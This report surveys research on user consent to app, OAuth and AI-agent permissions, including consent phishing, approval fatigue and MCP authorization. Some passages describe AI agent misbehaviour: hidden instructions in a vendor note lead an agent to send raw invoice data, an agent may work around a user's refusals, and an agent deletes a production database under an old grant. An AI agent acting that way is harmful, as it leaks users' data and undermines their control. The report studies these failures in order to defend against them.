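Even if a developer asks for too much access and a reviewer approves the request, the user can still refuse. This safeguard works only if users notice what the screen lists, understand it, and can say no without giving up the whole application. Because a grant can last for months, they also have to remember it, or they won't know to revoke it. Researchers have tested each condition, mostly on Android phones and sometimes on OAuth grants, and found that each condition failed for many users.

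### Attention

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users, and about 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop and had them install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security. They then asked each person what had been on the permissions page. Of the 24 people they counted, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and 10 had never noticed them. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) reports that a different team repeated the question four years later and found that 13% of participants opened the permissions.

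Three people in the coffee shop said they used to read permissions but had stopped. At the time, about 90% of apps showed a permission warning, and people respond less to anything they see that often, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed warnings over a working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people saw permission warnings while installing apps over three weeks. By the end, 55% of those who always saw the same design still behaved safely, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings varied in appearance, according to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*.

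*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 attempt to repeat an experiment on habituation that apparently failed to reproduce the original result. But the 2019 team paid participants to take the risk seriously and used a different statistical test, so the two results are hard to compare. The broader pattern is well supported, since most quantitative studies have found that people dismiss security notifications more often than they should (*I'm trying not to get hacked*, 2026).

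Users may ignore an OAuth consent screen even if they rarely see one. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) points out that people who learn to ignore warnings in one system may ignore similar ones elsewhere. Approvals given to agents have the same problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference.

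### Comprehension

Felt, Ha and colleagues also asked each survey respondent three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people (2.6%) got all three right, and the average score was 21%.

The scoring was strict. To get full marks for "Read SMS or MMS" in one version of the question, a respondent had to tick both the messages they had sent and those they had received, and nothing else. None of the 54 people who saw that version did so, although most knew that the permission didn't let an app send messages. Overall, 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. So most people had some idea what a permission was about, but they couldn't say exactly what it allowed.

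Some of the confusion came from Android's large category headings. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

People found it even harder to work out what an app couldn't do. In the coffee shop, the researchers asked each participant whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Of the 21 people whose app lacked that permission, 11 wrongly said it could. One had some experience as an Android developer but didn't know whether texting had its own permission or came with another. To rule something out, users would have had to know the rest of the 134 permissions Android then had. Someone connecting a program to Microsoft Graph would need to know several hundred.

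Shorter prompts haven't solved this. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed 359 people the prompts that newer iPhones and Android phones display while an app is running. Each person answered four questions about what the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% got the scope of every permission right, and more than 60% thought the permissions covered things they didn't. 37% believed that access to the camera also let an app look through existing photos. But fewer than a quarter knew that letting an Android app "make and manage phone calls" also let it read the phone's unique ID. The 6.1% can't be compared directly with the 2.6% from 2012, because the questions and permissions were different, but neither figure suggests that many people can predict what they are allowing.

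### Context and choice

Even a user who understood a permission might want to allow it in some situations and not in others. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% of cases the screen was off.

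The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. One shows a game of solitaire that was open while Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where the phone is. At the end of the week, the researchers showed people these screenshots and asked whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests. For about half of those, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it did. One person said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Of the 36 people, 30 would have blocked at least one request.

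These people had technically agreed to all of it. But they had to accept every permission on the installation list or none, and the list didn't show when the app would use each one. Most OAuth grants work the same way. Someone who lets a travel app read their mail so it can find a flight confirmation has no way to object when the app reads the rest of it at night.

### Memory

*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied OAuth grants by asking 432 Google users whether they remembered giving another company's app access to their account. Later, 214 of them installed a browser extension that let the researchers check their answers against the list of connected apps in their Google settings. Of the 95 people in this group who had said no or weren't sure, 52 had connected an app.

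The extension then showed people up to three of their own apps. Among the 143 who had any, 33% couldn't remember authorising at least one of them, and 49% hadn't known that at least one had access to their Google data. Several had deleted an app from their phone and assumed this ended its access. About four in five said they rarely or never reviewed their connected apps, but after seeing the list, 95% said they would like a reminder at least once a year.

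The participants were younger than the general population, and people often want to seem careful when researchers question them. Both factors probably made the results look better, so forgotten grants may be even more common among the public.

The participants also worried most about the permission "See your personal info", which they found vague, but were mostly relaxed about apps that could read or delete their email. Some assumed Google had already checked everything. One wrote of an app that merely used Google's consent screen, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google."

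### The fake Google Docs

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received an email, apparently from someone they knew, inviting them to view a document. The attack worked like this:

1. The user clicked a button to open the document, and the link led to Google's real authorization server.
2. Google showed its real consent screen. An app calling itself "Google Docs" wanted to read, send, delete and manage the user's email, and to manage their contacts.
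3. If the user agreed, Google issued an access token to the app, which belonged to the attacker and had nothing to do with Google Docs.
4. The app used the token to send the same invitation to the user's contacts.

Security specialists call this consent phishing. Ordinary phishing sends people to a fake login page to steal their password, so they can protect themselves by checking the web address. Here the address was genuine and nobody stole a password. Two-factor authentication didn't help either, because the real user was logging in.

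Google disabled the app within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion users, so that could still have been as many as a million people.

The consent screen described the access accurately, but the developer had given the app a false name, so a user could have read and understood every word and still been fooled. A suspicious user could click on the name to see the developer's email address, but few people would think to do that for an app called Google Docs. Someone who knew how Google worked might have noticed that the real Google Docs has no need to ask for permission to manage your email, but that is a lot to expect from a person opening a document from a friend.

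In 2011, André DeMarre had already described almost the same attack in a message to the OAuth working group's mailing list. In his example, a malicious app used a trusted company's name.

### Checking the developer

After the worm, Google tightened its checks on developers and added a warning screen for apps it hadn't verified. It also limits how many users an unverified app can have. Microsoft began verifying publishers in 2020, and later that year stopped users from approving most new apps from publishers it hadn't verified.

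Verification helps with what users are worst placed to judge, which is who is asking for access. But it has to be hard to cheat. In late 2022 attackers posed as real companies to get Microsoft's verified badge, then used it to make malicious apps look trustworthy. A badge that attackers can get may be worse than none, given how readily participants in Balash's study trusted anything connected to Google. Verification also shows only who the developer is, not how they will use the data. Kogan used his own name with Facebook, so confirming his identity would not have warned users.

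Companies can also take the decision away from individual users by requiring an administrator to approve an app before employees connect it to their work accounts. Microsoft has gradually made this the default for more kinds of access. The case for it became stronger in 2025, when callers posing as technical support talked employees at several companies into connecting a malicious version of a Salesforce tool called Data Loader. Salesforce responded by stopping most users from connecting apps that an administrator hadn't installed.

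An administrator sees more requests than an ordinary employee and can take time to investigate them. But the administrator may approve an app for everybody, so one mistake can expose the whole company. None of the comprehension studies above tested administrators, and there is no obvious reason to think approving apps all day makes them immune to habituation. People connecting a personal account have no administrator to ask.

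Defenders of platform review are right that a platform can act quickly. Google had issued every token for the fake Google Docs app, so it could revoke them all at once, without waiting for victims to realise what had happened. This limited the damage far more than the consent screen did, but it worked because the worm was easy to notice. An app that quietly copied mail from a few hundred people could have lasted much longer.

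### Declining part of a request

In 2012, Felt, Ha and colleagues advised against letting users refuse some of an app's permissions while granting others. They thought people understood permissions too poorly to choose between them, so a switch for each permission would complicate the screen without giving users real control.

People do refuse individual permissions when they can, as the phone studies below show. A harder problem is that software has to keep working after a partial refusal. OAuth allows partial grants, and in 2018 Google proposed letting users approve permissions one by one. But in September 2021, Balash and colleagues found that popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom still made all-or-nothing requests.

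Agents have made the issue more pressing. In April 2026 Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, began letting users choose which of their accounts an app could reach (*Improved OAuth experience for consent and management*, 2026). Later that year it added optional scopes, which Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez describe in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*. Their main example is an MCP server that requests a broad set of permissions because an agent could, in theory, use all of them. Most users wouldn't want an agent to have that much access, but before the change they could only approve the full request or reject it.

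Developers now mark each scope as required or optional. Suppose an app requests these four:

| Scope | What it covers | Developer's setting |
|---|---|---|
| `user-details.read` | Reading the user's details | Required |
| `workers-scripts.write` | Changing programs that run on Cloudflare | Required |
| `workers-kv-storage.write` | Changing stored data | Optional |
| `zone.read` | Reading settings for a web domain | Optional |

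The user can untick the last two scopes, and the access token will then contain only the first two. If the app later requests only `workers-scripts.write` and `zone.read`, the consent screen shows only those. The app can no longer assume it received every scope it requested, so it has to check.

Other services already allowed partial consent. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), Cloudflare's feature is new because it lets the developer decide which scopes users can decline. This makes partial consent practical, because the developer knows what the app can work without, but it also leaves the choice with the party that has the most reason to ask for too much. A developer can mark every scope as required, and apps that haven't adopted the feature work as before.

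Optional scopes also start ticked, so a user who clicks straight through grants the full request. Cloudflare chose this to avoid turning the screen into a long checklist, and describes the feature as for "security conscious users". It hasn't published figures on how often people untick anything. Going by the attention studies, most people probably won't, unless the developer's request is excessive enough to catch their eye. A better default would be to leave optional scopes unticked and let the agent ask for one when a task needs it, although that would mean more prompts.

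### Asking at the moment of use

iPhones have asked for permissions while an app is running since 2012, and Android phones since 2015. For example, an app asks for the camera when the user first tries to take a picture. The user can refuse and keep using the app. Defenders of these runtime prompts argue that they fixed much of what was wrong with the old installation lists, and there is decent evidence for this.

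In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) recorded how 131 people used their phones for about a month, and occasionally asked them whether they would allow a request that an app had just made. The researchers then calculated how often different permission systems would have matched those answers. Asking once, on first use, and reusing the answer would have matched 84% of the time, while approving everything at installation would have matched only 25%.

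The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Participants wanted to block 60% of requests, so approving everything should have matched about 40% of their answers, not 25%. The lower figure presumably comes from a different way of counting. The phones also ran an older version of Android, so the researchers simulated first-use prompts and never saw people respond to real ones. Still, first-use prompts did much better than approving everything on either figure.

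In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) studied how people responded to real prompts. They followed 157 people for six weeks and asked about their decisions right after they made them. People accepted 84% of requests, but 49% of participants refused at least one. Their reasons were mostly sensible. In 68% of approvals, they wanted a feature that needed the permission, and in 41% of refusals, they thought the app shouldn't need it. Only 10% of approvals came from people who said they wanted the screen to go away. Three of the four researchers worked at Google, which makes Android, but they reported some results unfavorable to it.

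A larger study had similar results. Cao (2020), in *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors, Expectations*, recruited 1,780 Android users in ten countries and tracked their decisions for 30 days. The resulting 2021 paper reported that people were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected, and about half as likely to refuse when the app gave an explanation. The second finding is less reassuring because developers write the explanations, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many leave out part of what the app is requesting.

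So runtime prompts gave people a real choice, at a time when they had some idea why the app was requesting access. They did much less for comprehension, since Shen's 6.1% comes from runtime prompts. Bonné and colleagues also found signs of poor comprehension. People were uncomfortable with 10% of their approvals immediately afterwards, but in a final survey, which also covered older approvals, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the access they had granted. The survey described that access more concretely, mentioning photos, for example, where the prompt had only mentioned storage, so some people may have been learning for the first time what they had agreed to.

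Runtime prompts also don't cover every permission an app gains later. Updates can still add permissions from a group the user has already approved, as they could in 2014. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of 2.24 million apps and found that 17% had added permissions this way. Tests on phones running Android 16 confirmed that no prompt appears. Google groups permissions to spare people from too many prompts, but telling users about these changes needn't be a burden. An app built for the study to do this produced 23 notifications in 96 days on one phone.

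Asking about every use would be much harder. In the 2015 study, apps used the 12 sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds, which is why phones ask only the first time. The prompt therefore works best when later uses resemble the first, as with a camera button. An OAuth client with a refresh token is often more like the apps that ran while the screen was off, because the user rarely sees it running.

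## Do people decide better when an agent asks?

Users have usually given an agent a task, so they have some idea why it's asking for permission. Phone users had less context when an app scanned for Wi-Fi networks while they played solitaire. But an agent's request can come long after the instruction, for a step the agent chose. A long task can also produce dozens of these requests. In most studies so far, people approved too much, though they did better when the prompt gave more information.

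### The picnic request

By Tuesday afternoon, Alice's assistant has chosen a park for Saturday's picnic and needs two more scopes, `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. An ordinary consent screen would list those scopes without mentioning Monday's instruction, so Alice may wonder why an app is suddenly asking to book a park, or suspect phishing. Chen and colleagues call this "context collapse". OAuth's designers assumed that the user had just clicked something in the app and would remember why it was asking.

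Alice probably wants to know which park the assistant picked and whether there is a fee, but the screen only lets her grant or deny the request, not ask about it. The assistant can't finish the job if she denies it. If she grants it, she agrees to a booking without seeing the details, so her approval of `parks.book` wouldn't prove that she had agreed to a particular spot for $25.

The draft says OAuth has no standard way to attach the original instruction to a later request so that the authorization server can verify it and show it to the user. Verification matters because a hijacked agent could invent a good reason for any request.

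### How often people say yes

Alice gets one confusing request, but developers who use coding agents, which write software and run commands, get far more. Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from these developers.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

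About three quarters of participants said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. But these were volunteers describing their own habits.

However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and they should approve those. A better test of their judgment is whether they notice dangerous commands.

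Anthropic ran that test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

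Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, and the testers weren't protecting their own code, so 13.6% may be too low for people who are. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. It also fits the older research on habituation.

Many users have found ways to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any Python program, which can do almost anything on the computer that its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. People had tired of approving narrow requests one by one and had given their agents permissions at least as broad as GitHub's `repo`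 scope.

### Constant prompts or a hidden reviewer

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner tested the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They gave the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder, set tasks under each available setting, and then tried to revoke the access. Most of the agents relied on frequent prompts. When the agents didn't prompt, users generally had little control over what happened.

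ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It freely opened Gmail, which chat mode could do only with permission.

Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but nobody could have predicted this from the words "Needs approval".

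Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no setting for revoking folder permissions. New sessions didn't inherit permissions from old ones, but if a user reopened an old session, its permissions were still active. OpenAI's Codex was more open about its automated reviewer, which was off by default but could be turned on by users. But the setting covered every tool in a session, so a user couldn't have automatic review for reading files and personal approval for sending mail.

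In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps. That should mean fewer prompts, but users will need to know which decisions the reviewer makes for them.

### Predicting what the user would say

Another way to reduce prompts is to learn from a user's earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data to complete a task. They could say yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

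Every question included a warning that the assistant might collect too much, but people still overshared more often than they withheld something necessary. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. So knowing what the task required helped, but people can't learn that from the name of a data type.

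The researchers then trained a system to predict each person's answers. It was right 85.1% of the time when it could use that person's earlier decisions, and 66.9% without them. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether language models could predict people's answers without past decisions when given their demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. It used data from 1,000 people in five studies, including this one, and the best of nine models matched 40.4% of answers. The prediction tasks differed, so that score isn't comparable with the 66.9%, but it suggests that a new user's agent will have to ask quite a few questions before it can guess well.

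Accuracy here also means matching the user's choices, so a perfect predictor would overshare whenever the user did. If it were trained on the choices of tired users who clicked through prompts, it would learn to approve nearly everything.

### Letting users write the rules

The obvious alternative is to let people set their own limits before the agent starts, while they have time to think. I would have expected this to work better than it did in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

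Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

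| | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Most of their rules didn't settle whether an action was allowed, because 114 of the 140 required the agent to ask. When the agent asked, they usually agreed, and a person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

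That approval rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left a more permissive group to answer them. But the 39.6% includes everything the rules blocked automatically, so this can't explain the weaker protection overall. Yan's data doesn't show the cause, though writing the rules may have made people feel they had already done the careful thinking.

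The experiment involved no real money or accounts. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving each action remained statistically reliable. Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample.

It is also unclear whether approving overreach was a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Nobody had asked for the call, but it is helpful, and users are free to accept extra help. I am more concerned that 17 of 23 people in that group let the agent read private messages.

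The categories were also coarse. A single rule for spending money had to cover both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't, so "allow" was too loose and "never" would have blocked the ride. "Ask" was a reasonable choice when the rules couldn't separate the two. Coarse categories weren't the whole problem, though. None of the day's tasks required private information, so "never" wouldn't have blocked any of them, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. They couldn't have known in advance that no task would need it.

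### When to interrupt

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines the timing of checks on an agent's work. Its participants were looking for mistakes rather than deciding what to permit, but they faced a similar choice between constant interruptions and finding problems too late.

One of the study's tasks was an eight-step shopping trip in which each step had an 87.5% chance of going right, so the chance of all eight going right was about 34% (0.875⁸). Someone who checks only at the end will usually find something wrong, and must then locate the first error and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking every step avoids that but wastes time on the steps that went well. To find the quickest schedule, the researchers use a model that works backwards from the end of the task, estimating the total time for each possible position of the next check.

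They tried this with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the model's schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people preferred it. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors, which cut the time by about 29%. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

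The accuracy figures came from agents available in 2025, and the model would schedule fewer checks for a more reliable agent. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, which is true when it fills a shopping basket but not when it sends a message to the wrong person. An agent should stop before an irreversible action even if it is usually right.

Claude Code's users seem to engage more with whole plans than with single commands. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans. But they do see a plan before the work starts, while they still remember what they wanted.

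### What better wording could fix

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on wording. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asking to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks harmless, so to see the problem, the user has to know what the agent put in the file and remember the original restriction.

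The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
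| The original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed a sentence above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Users had to compare this themselves with the original instruction, which appeared on the same screen. The software took these facts from its own record of what the agent had done, so a hijacked agent couldn't supply a false explanation.

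Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from reorganising it was uncertain, because the range of plausible effects included zero. Neither of the two fullest prompts worked well when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

A permission vocabulary could supply much of the missing information if it had terms for the recipient, the amount and the particular file, and a way to carry the user's instruction from Monday to Tuesday. `parks.book` has none of these. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, because their participants worried much more about deletions they couldn't reverse.

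Describing what an action does in terms that users recognise would also help. Yan sorted 120 agent tools into broad read, write and admin scopes, then compared the actions these implied with human reviewers' labels, such as "send", "spend" and "delete". The scopes matched the full set of labels for only 16.7% of the tools, while a language model that read the tools' descriptions matched it for 72.5%.

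Better wording won't make people read the fiftieth prompt. Hossain's volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half the requests were bad, so they had good reason to stay alert. Real users see mostly harmless requests. With the best prompt in that study, 50 decisions at the same pace would take about 28 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. Few people would put up with that, so detailed prompts are practical only if the agent asks much less often. Yan's participants still approved a lot of overreach, even though they saw plain descriptions that included the relevant data, recipient or amount.

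Refusals need clearer terms too. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging a program. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals or found a way around them. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing to let an agent read a password file and forbidding any approach that needs the password. A user who clicks "deny" could mean either, and OAuth has no scope for the broader refusal.

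## How does the Model Context Protocol authorize an agent?

Agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) usually ask for permission after a server has refused them. The server rejects the agent's tool call and lists the scopes the agent lacks. The program running the agent then sends the user to an ordinary OAuth consent screen. The current rules are in MCP's *Authorization*, part of the specification released on 28 July 2026. They affect a lot of software, since developers were by then downloading MCP's code libraries more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

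The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth's roles. The program that runs the agent, such as a chat app or a coding tool, is the client. The MCP server, which offers tools for something like a calendar or a code repository, is the resource server.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so the 41% of live servers that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found offering tools without authentication were not breaking its rules.

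Under the specification, local servers should not use this flow. A local server is a program on the user's own computer that exchanges text with the client through standard input and output (STDIO). It should instead take its credentials from its environment, often a token the user has saved in a settings file. No consent screen appears, and the agent gets whatever access that token carries. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a local server also runs with the same privileges as the client. It may therefore be able to read files that no scope covers.

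### From a refused request to a token

The specification's examples involve a server that holds files. An agent that wants to read one goes through these steps:

1. The client calls the server without a token, and the server refuses:

   ```
   HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
   WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
                            resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
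   ```

When an MCP client calls a server without a valid token, the server replies with the address of a document about itself and the scope the request needs, in this case `files:read`. The client downloads the document, which names the authorization server and may list some scopes in a field called `scopes_supported`. It then downloads the authorization server's own description to find out where to send the user. The client also needs an ID that the authorization server will accept. Its developers could register it in advance, but an agent may connect to servers they have never heard of, so the preferred method is for the client to use as its ID a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it. The client then opens the user's browser at the authorization server and requests `files:read`, and the user logs in and decides whether to consent. The request includes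 `resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com`, which names the MCP server that will receive the token. If the user agrees, the browser returns to the client with a code. If a sender's name comes with the code, the client checks that it matches the authorization server it chose earlier. The client then exchanges the code for an access token, and perhaps a refresh token, and repeats its original call with the access token attached.

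The specification leaves the consent screen to the authorization server, so all the problems with older consent screens can recur. The screen may even show a false client name. Many agents run on the user's own computer and receive the authorization code there, and a web address can't prove which local program is listening. An attacker's program can present a well-known agent's address as its own ID, and the user will see that agent's name. The fake Google Docs app fooled people in much the same way. Under the security guidance, authorization servers should show extra warnings for clients that receive codes only on the user's computer.

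### One token for one server

An agent might use a dozen MCP servers, and one of them could be malicious. If every server accepted the same tokens, a malicious recipe server could use the token it received to read the user's files on another server. MCP servers must therefore reject any token that the authorization server issued for a different server. They also must not pass the client's token on to another service, so an MCP server that fetches mail from Gmail needs a separate token from Google.

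That second token creates a subtler problem. Suppose the mail server uses a single client ID with Google for all the agents that connect to it:

1. The user approves the mail server once, and Google stores a cookie in the browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the mail server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks, Google finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the mail server gives the attacker's client a code that it can exchange for a token.

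This attack works only if the outside service doesn't ask the user for consent again, so Google is only an example. To prevent it, the guidance requires the MCP server to show its own consent page for each new client before sending the user to the outside service. The page must name the client and list the scopes it wants at that service.

Binding a token to one server limits where a thief can use it, but the token's scopes still determine how much the thief can do there.

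### Asking for more access

Suppose the agent now wants to edit the file, but its token covers only `files:read`. The server sends a different refusal:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
                         error="insufficient_scope",
                         resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         error_description="Editing this file requires write access"
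```

In step-up authorization, the client adds `files:write` to the scopes it requested before, sends the user back to the authorization server, and retries the edit with the new token. The MCP server should list every scope the edit requires in one reply, so that a single action doesn't lead to several consent screens. If the edit still fails after a few tries, the client should stop retrying.

Step-up authorization lets an agent start with little access, which is better than asking for everything at installation. But while the server can explain a refusal in `error_description`, the client's request to the authorization server has no standard place for that explanation, so Alice may still not know why an app wants to book a park.

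The server also sends this refusal only when the token lacks a required scope. WorkOS, a company that sells login and authorization software, describes an agent that calls `delete_production_database` three hours after the user granted `admin:write`. The token is valid and covers the call, so the deletion goes ahead. MCP gives the server no standard way to require a person to confirm they are still there before the call runs.

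Some clients have been slow to support even the basic flow. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported having to log out completely and consent again to add a missing scope. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the company's instructions for building apps differed from MCP's rules on step-up.

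### When the server gives no hint

Under the specification, servers "SHOULD" suggest a scope in the first refusal, but they don't have to. According to an earlier Model Context Protocol proposal, this is partly because MCP's maintainers didn't want to force developers to add the header in complicated setups. If the suggestion is missing, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`. If that list is missing too, the client omits the scope and the authorization server has to choose.

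MCP clients request everything because they are general-purpose programs. A chat app that has just connected to an accounting server doesn't know which of the server's scopes matter for the user's question. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, requesting them all lets the authorization server and the user decide, which minimises friction while following least privilege.

Judging by the studies of consent screens, showing users the longest possible list of permissions is a poor way to achieve least privilege.

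The same guidance lists "Publishing all possible scopes in `scopes_supported`" as a common mistake. It warns that if a client requests every scope the server lists, an attacker could steal a token that carries `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*`. Users may also refuse a request that lists too many scopes, and revoking such a broad token interrupts everything the agent was doing.

The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the server's list is short. The specification says `scopes_supported` should contain the minimum needed for basic functions, with the rest left to step-up authorization. But a developer could easily take the name to mean every scope the server supports. An agent using the imaginary office service, with its 32 combinations of object and action, would then request 32 scopes to look up one meeting. If the server's first refusal suggested the scope needed, the agent would request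 only that one.

Requiring the suggestion would be safer, even if it gave server developers more work. Clients could also filter the list of scopes themselves. *Add ScopeSelectorDelegate to enhance OAuth options for scope filtering* (halllo, 2026), a proposed change to one of MCP's code libraries, would let them do this. Someone would still have to decide which scopes to leave out.

The guidance makes a similar compromise about later refusals. It describes three approaches for servers:

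| Approach | Scopes the server lists |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Those the current action needs |
| Recommended | Those, plus related scopes that are often useful together |
| Extended | All of the above, plus others the client may soon need |

The recommended approach gives agents some access they haven't needed yet to reduce the number of prompts. The guidance warns against bundling unrelated privileges for this purpose, but each developer has to decide which privileges are related.

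### The loop behind the union rule

The 2025 specification didn't clearly state that a client should add new scopes to its old ones. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes what happened as a result. Soormally, who works for WunderGraph, a company that sells software for building APIs, was testing an MCP server for staff records with the official example client. The `get_employees` tool needed the `employees:read` scope, and `update_employee_mood` needed `employees:write`.

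1. The agent connected with `employees:read` and fetched the list of employees.
2. It tried to update an employee's mood, and the server asked for `employees:write`.
3. The client requested only `employees:write`, so its new token could no longer read.
4. The next request that needed `employees:read` failed. The client requested only that scope and lost `employees:write`.
5. The browser opened for authorization again and again.

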